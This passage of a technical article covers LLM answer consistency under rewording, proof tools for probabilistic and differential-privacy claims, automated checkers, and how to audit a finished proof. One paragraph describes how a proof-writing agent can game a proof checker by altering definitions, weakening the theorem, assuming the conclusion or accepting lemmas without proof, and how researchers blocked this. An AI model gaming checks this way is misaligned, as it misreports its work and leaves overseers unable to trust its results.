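| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

The type of rewording mattered a great deal. GPT-5.4-mini got both the original and the reworded question right 98.7% of the time when the rewording put the question in the passive voice, but only 72.4% of the time when it changed "if P then Q" to "if not Q then not P".

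With more reasoning, the share of question families that GPT-5.4 got entirely right rose from 50% to 94% on nested negations. On questions about "all" and "some", it fell from 92% to 20% because the model wrongly answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions. Gu and Chen count such a family as inconsistent even if the model gives that same wrong answer every time, so the last column reflects correctness as well as consistency. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies and may do better.

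### When answers should differ

A model can be consistent because it fails on nearly every question. Llama-3.1-8B received conflicting grades on only 4.2% of the short factual questions, far fewer than GPT-4.1, but it answered about 1% of them correctly and declined to answer roughly 95%. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) also found that highly consistent models were often inaccurate. If a model reliably gives the wrong answer to one wording, forcing its answers to other wordings to match would replace any correct ones with the wrong one.

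Some rewordings should change the answer in a predictable way. "Is the ground wet?" and "Is the ground not wet?" should get opposite answers, so the output relation must pair "yes" with "no". The tests in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, by Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues, include antonyms and phrases that invite the model to agree. Adding "right?" to a factual question may reasonably change the tone of a reply, but it should not change whether the model says the fact is true.

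A synonym table can also discard information that the wording carries. A patient who reports "crushing" chest pain may need more urgent advice than one who reports "discomfort", and a canonical form that merges the two would prevent a medical assistant from telling them apart. The proof of consistency would still be valid, because the mistake is in the input relation.

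## Tools, and how to judge a finished proof

Mistakes in some of the sparse vector proofs described earlier went unnoticed for years. Proof-checking software would have rejected these proofs, but it requires someone to write out every step in a formal language. The tools differ in which programs they accept and which claims they can express.

### Choosing a tool

EasyCrypt suits claims of exact equality, such as the one about the option-shuffling harness. As *Formalization of security* (2026) explains, it combines pRHL with logics that bound the probability of an event. It also passes routine conditions to SMT solvers, which settle many logical and arithmetic questions automatically. Cryptographers have used it on encryption, digital signatures and electronic voting.

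The Clutch logics run in Rocq, where the user guides each proof step by step. They accept programs that store functions and pass them around. logsem's code repository, *Clutch Project*, includes logics for program equivalence, privacy, error probabilities, expected costs and concurrent programs.

VCVio is a Lean library for programs that make black-box calls to procedures, called *oracles*. Its documentation page *Quantitative Relational Program Logic (eRHL)* describes a layer that covers pRHL, total variation distance and "apRHL". The label "apRHL" is misleading because the form on that page lets a coupling violate the output relation with probability ε. This is an additive bound like δ, without the factor e^ε used in differential privacy. VCVio is also still changing. *Game Hopping in Lean* (2026) presents HOPSCOTCH, a tool for proofs that change a program in small steps. Its developers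 moved the tool to a new version of VCVio after release.

SampCert, the Lean library from *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy*, supports privacy proofs for discrete noise. Sato's *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) covers continuous noise, including the Gaussian noise common in private training. With Gaussian noise, the ratio between two runs' probabilities has no upper limit, so no finite ε works with δ = 0. Rényi differential privacy instead limits an average of a power of that ratio, and Sato proves several ways to convert this limit into ε and δ. For a count that changes by at most 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 10, the simplest conversion gives ε ≈ 0.53 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

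| Tool | Programs | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| EasyCrypt | Simple step-by-step programs that can call unknown procedures | Equal distributions, bounds on an event's probability; apRHL in a variant |
| Clutch logics (Rocq) | Programs that store and pass functions | Equivalence, differential privacy, error bounds, expected cost |
| VCVio (Lean) | Programs that query oracles | Equal distributions, total variation distance, expected values |
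| SampCert (Lean) | Discrete noise and programs built from it | Differential privacy, correct sampling |
| Isabelle libraries | Mathematical functions that return distributions | Differential privacy, Rényi differential privacy |

The choice between Rocq and Lean may soon matter less. In *Iris in Lean*, de Medeiros, Soeser and colleagues (2026) ported almost all of Iris, the framework Clutch is built on, from Rocq to Lean and used the port to build a new logic for probabilistic programs.

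Large proofs take a lot of work. Ma, Tsai and colleagues (2026) report in *ShannonProver* that experts spent a few person-weeks on the EasyCrypt proof for MEE-CBC, an encryption scheme. They estimate a few person-months for ChaCha20-Poly1305, which protects web traffic. The proof for ML-KEM, a recent standard designed to resist quantum computers, took more than ten experts one or two years.

### Letting a solver find the coupling

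The hardest choice in a coupling proof is often how to match the random draws. *Synthesizing Coupling Proofs of Differential Privacy* (2017) turns this choice into a puzzle for a constraint solver. One of its examples adds 10 to a number x, adds Laplace noise and returns the result. The inputs to the two runs differ by at most 1. The method writes down these conditions:

1. At the start, the inputs are adjacent and the cost is zero.
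2. The first line adds 10 to x in both runs.
3. At the random draw, an unknown coupling relates the two new values and adds an unknown amount to the cost.
4. At the end, the cost is at most ε, and if run A returns some value, run B returns the same one.

The solver fills in the unknowns by choosing from a short list of couplings, which keeps the search manageable. It can give both runs the same noise, which adds no privacy loss, or make run B's value exactly k higher than run A's, which adds the usual Laplace privacy loss. It can also choose between these two based on run A's value, the kind of matching that Clutch-DP uses for Above Threshold. In this example, sharing the noise fails condition 4 because the outputs can differ by 1. Setting k = 0 makes the outputs equal and adds a privacy loss of at most ε, so k = 0 is the solution.

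*Constraint-Based Synthesis of Coupling Proofs* (Albarghouthi and Hsu, 2018) extended the idea beyond privacy. One example program makes a fair coin from a biased one by flipping it twice, starting again if the flips agree, and otherwise returning the first flip. To show that the result is fair, we compare two copies of the program and give the second copy the first one's flips in reverse order. Both copies then stop at the same time with opposite results, so heads and tails are equally likely. The solver has to find a function f, here the swap, that works for every possible pair of flips, but it never has to calculate the probability of heads.

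### Turning privacy into a running total

A *self-product* turns a privacy proof into an ordinary check on one program without randomness. *Proving differential privacy in Hoare logic* (2014) introduced the method and checked its examples in EasyCrypt. For a program that adds Laplace noise to the number of patients with diabetes, the self-product is:

```
count⟨1⟩ ← diabetes(records⟨1⟩)
count⟨2⟩ ← diabetes(records⟨2⟩)
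v        ← any whole number
noisy⟨1⟩ ← v
noisy⟨2⟩ ← v
cost     ← cost + ε · |count⟨1⟩ − count⟨2⟩|
```

The transformed program replaces the random draw with an arbitrary value v. If, for every v, the outputs are equal and the total privacy loss is at most ε at the end, then the original program is ε-differentially private. A general theorem justifies this inference and does not need to be proved again for each program.

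In *Verifying Differential Privacy in TLA+ via Self-Products*, Yavuz (2026) automated the translation for TLA+, a language for describing and checking systems. One example, SmartSum, publishes noisy running totals and groups the numbers into blocks to limit the error. If one number differs between the runs, the privacy loss stays at zero until the program reaches that number. Publishing the number adds at most ε, and publishing the total of its block adds at most another ε, so the program is 2ε-private.

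TLA+'s model checker can test this for a small range of numbers, while its proof system covers all of them. But the proof system can't yet reason about real numbers, so Yavuz had to assume some simple facts about them. The rule for noise always makes the two values equal, so it can't reproduce the proof of Above Threshold, which keeps some pairs of values one apart.

### Checking Gaussian noise and finding violations

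For small enough programs, a tool can skip the coupling and calculate the probabilities. Bhusal and colleagues do this for programs with Gaussian noise and no loops. Their tool, DiPApprox, computes this sum over all outputs o:

Σ max(P_A(o) − e^ε · P_B(o), 0)

The sum is the largest amount by which any event's probability on one input exceeds e^ε times its probability on the other, because the worst event contains exactly the outputs with a positive difference. DiPApprox computes lower and upper bounds on the sum. If the upper bound is at most δ for every pair of inputs, the program is private. If the lower bound is above δ for some pair, the program is not private. Otherwise, the tool returns "unknown" and can retry with higher precision, although it may never decide if the sum equals δ.

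With five queries, each with a true answer of 0 or 1, DiPApprox took 77 seconds to check a Gaussian version of Above Threshold for all pairs of inputs. With 25 queries, it took over seven minutes to check a single pair and ran out of memory when checking all pairs. It rejected two leaky versions within about two seconds. These tests used δ = 0.01, ten times the value that would permit the one-in-a-thousand password leak described earlier.

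*SuperDP* (Chatterjee, Goharshady and Žikelić, 2026) looks only for violations. It searches for two similar inputs and, instead of an event, a non-negative function f of the output whose average is more than e^ε times as large on one input as on the other. For the coin-flip survey, f can be 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", giving averages of 0.75 and 0.25, which rules out every ε below ln 3. When exact averages are hard to calculate, SuperDP uses a lower bound on the larger average and an upper bound on the smaller.

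They compared SuperDP with CheckDP, which analyses a program's code, and StatDP, which runs the program many times. The table shows the largest ε that each tool ruled out for five of the 15 test programs:

| Program | Smallest true ε | SuperDP | CheckDP | StatDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip survey | 1.10 | 1 | over 15 (wrong) | 1 |
| Geometric noise | 0.69 | 0.6 | error | 1.3 (wrong) |
| Broken SmartSum | none | over 15 | over 15 | timed out |
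| Very rare leak | none | over 15 | error | failed |
| Sparse vector technique | 1 | timed out | 0.9 | 0.9 |

SuperDP gave or tied for the best valid result on 13 programs, and took under three seconds on all but one of them. It timed out on the other two because they compare noisy values, which its polynomial formulas handle badly. StatDP missed the rare leak because that program returns the same output at least 999,999 times in a million. SuperDP can't test claims that include a δ.

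### When a language model writes the proof

Language models can now write many of these proofs. Ma and colleagues built an EasyCrypt system in which one agent breaks a theorem into smaller lemmas and others prove them. Given only the definitions and the final theorem, it completed the proof for MEE-CBC in 2 hours and the one for ChaCha20-Poly1305 in about 5 hours. The ChaCha20-Poly1305 proof cost about $420. Claude Opus 5 in an ordinary coding tool took 8 hours on ChaCha20-Poly1305, and the older Opus 4.8 failed. EasyCrypt's public examples include expert proofs of both theorems, so the models may have seen them in training, though the wider tests also included an unpublished project.

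A common mistake was to replace a procedure call with the procedure's code too early. The agent can then no longer use lemmas about the call, even though the step looks like progress. Ma and colleagues wrote ordinary software that shows the agent which lemmas still apply. They also start a second agent from an earlier point when the first gets stuck, which raised the success rate on the harder kinds of lemma from 67% to 90%.

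In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to prove all 4,257 lemmas in the four core parts of Iris in Rocq. These proofs are also public, so the model may have seen them in training. The 72 lemmas Claude proved for the unfinished Lean version are a better test, although Rocq proofs of them may have helped. The harness proof is far shorter than most of this work, so writing it is unlikely to be the main difficulty.

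A proof checker checks whether each step follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file. An agent can therefore cheat by changing the definitions, weakening the theorem, adding the conclusion as an assumption, or using a command that accepts a lemma without proof. To prevent this, Ma and colleagues kept the final theorem and its definitions fixed, while Kan and colleagues rejected added assumptions, unfinished proofs, and missing or altered lemmas.

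These checks don't help if the original statement is wrong. In *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote several of the theorems and proofs, and Lean checked them all. The human reviewers still had to confirm that the theorems expressed the intended properties.

### An audit, starting with the statement

An auditor should read the final theorem and every definition it uses before looking at the proof. The input relation must allow real pairs of inputs, and the output relation must forbid some bad pair of outputs. The auditor should also check familiar names, because they can have unexpected meanings, as "apRHL" does in VCVio.

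Good documentation makes a finished proof easier to judge. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the paper on the verified agent interpreter, has an index that gives the Lean file and line for its theorems. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), a mathematics paper written largely by AI agents, comes with a list of differences between its text and the formal statements.

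### What the proof assumes

Both Rocq and Lean have a command that lists a theorem's *axioms*, the statements it uses without proof. The Clutch repository prints such a list, which contains only standard principles of logic and facts about real numbers. An unfinished Lean proof appears in the list as an extra axiom. The list is worth checking in VCVio because, according to a note on one theorem, part of its proof needs mathematics that the library doesn't yet have. That theorem connects eRHL judgments to actual couplings, so other results may rely on it.

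The list doesn't include conditions written into the theorem itself. If a theorem begins "suppose the network's scores differ by at most 0.2", the proof can be valid even when that condition is false. The auditor has to ask for evidence that each condition holds and check that the conditions are consistent with each other, which the printed assumptions for gradient descent were not.

### Whether the company runs the code in the proof

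Most proofs are about a model of a program, written in the proof tool's own language. A developer who rewrites the model in Python may introduce a mistake that the proof doesn't cover. One solution is to generate the working code from the verified version. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026), an agent wrote and proved 1,859 lines of Rocq for a program that simulates a simple processor, and the system translated them into 2,848 lines of C++. Input and output were not verified, and the translator could have bugs, so the researchers also ran 265 tests and 12 hours of automated bug-hunting.

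Sato notes that changing one line can destroy a program's privacy, so the auditor should also check that the proof covers the version in use.

### Whether the noise is what the proof says

Privacy proofs often assume exact Laplace noise, but computers store only a limited number of digits. Ilya Mironov showed in 2012 that the resulting rounding can break the guarantee. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If the true answer is 0 and the noise is 0.0513, it publishes 0.0513. To publish the same number when the true answer is 1, it would need noise of −0.9487, but it can only store that as −0.949, so it would publish 0.051. Anyone who sees 0.0513 therefore knows that the true answer wasn't 1, so no finite ε holds. Real computers keep about 16 digits, but the same thing happens in the last few digits.

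Whole-number noise from a verified sampler, such as SampCert's, avoids this problem. The sampler can still leak information if it takes longer to produce larger noise and an observer can time it.

### Whether a broken version fails

The last step is to break the program on purpose and run the proof again. For example, if an auditor removes the noise from one count, the proof should fail at that line. If it still succeeds, something is wrong with the statement, the assumptions or the tool.

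Yavuz's translation shows why this is useful. When the two runs of a program reach a branch, his self-product waits until their conditions are equal. If a program reports whether a certain patient is in the database, and the patient is in only one of the two databases, the conditions never become equal and the self-product never finishes. The privacy check covers only finished runs, so the program passes. TLA+'s model checker normally reports that the self-product is stuck, but a proof of the privacy check alone would not reveal it.

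A failed proof doesn't show that the program is unsafe, because the proof may need a different coupling. A tool such as SuperDP can sometimes show that the program is unsafe by finding a real violation.

### Auditing the option-shuffling harness

The harness's theorem matches its maker's claim about the order of the options, but an option such as "both A and B" may refer to the wrong options after a shuffle. The theorem remains true because both runs use the same muddled question, so proving it doesn't rule out this error. The maker should exclude or reword such questions.

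The proof also relies on the black-box call rule, so the auditor should look for anything that breaks it, such as memory, stored replies or access to the question file.

To compare the real code with the proof, the auditor can test all 24 orders of a four-option question with all 24 shuffles. For each combination, applying the matched shuffle to the reordered question should produce exactly the same prompt as applying the original shuffle to the original question. This takes 576 comparisons per question and no calls to the model.

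The shuffle may not be perfectly uniform. Suppose the code draws a 32-bit random number and uses the remainder after division by 24 to pick a shuffle. Since 2³² isn't a multiple of 24, 16 of the shuffles are slightly more likely than the others. The total variation distance from a uniform shuffle is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁹, so the distributions of answers in the two runs can differ by at most twice that. The maker should then claim near-equality instead of exact equality, although the difference is too small to matter in practice.

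Finally, the auditor can replace the random shuffle with a fixed one and rerun the proof, which should then fail. If the checker still accepts the proof, the input relation may allow only files that list the options in the same order, and the claim holds for those files without any shuffling.
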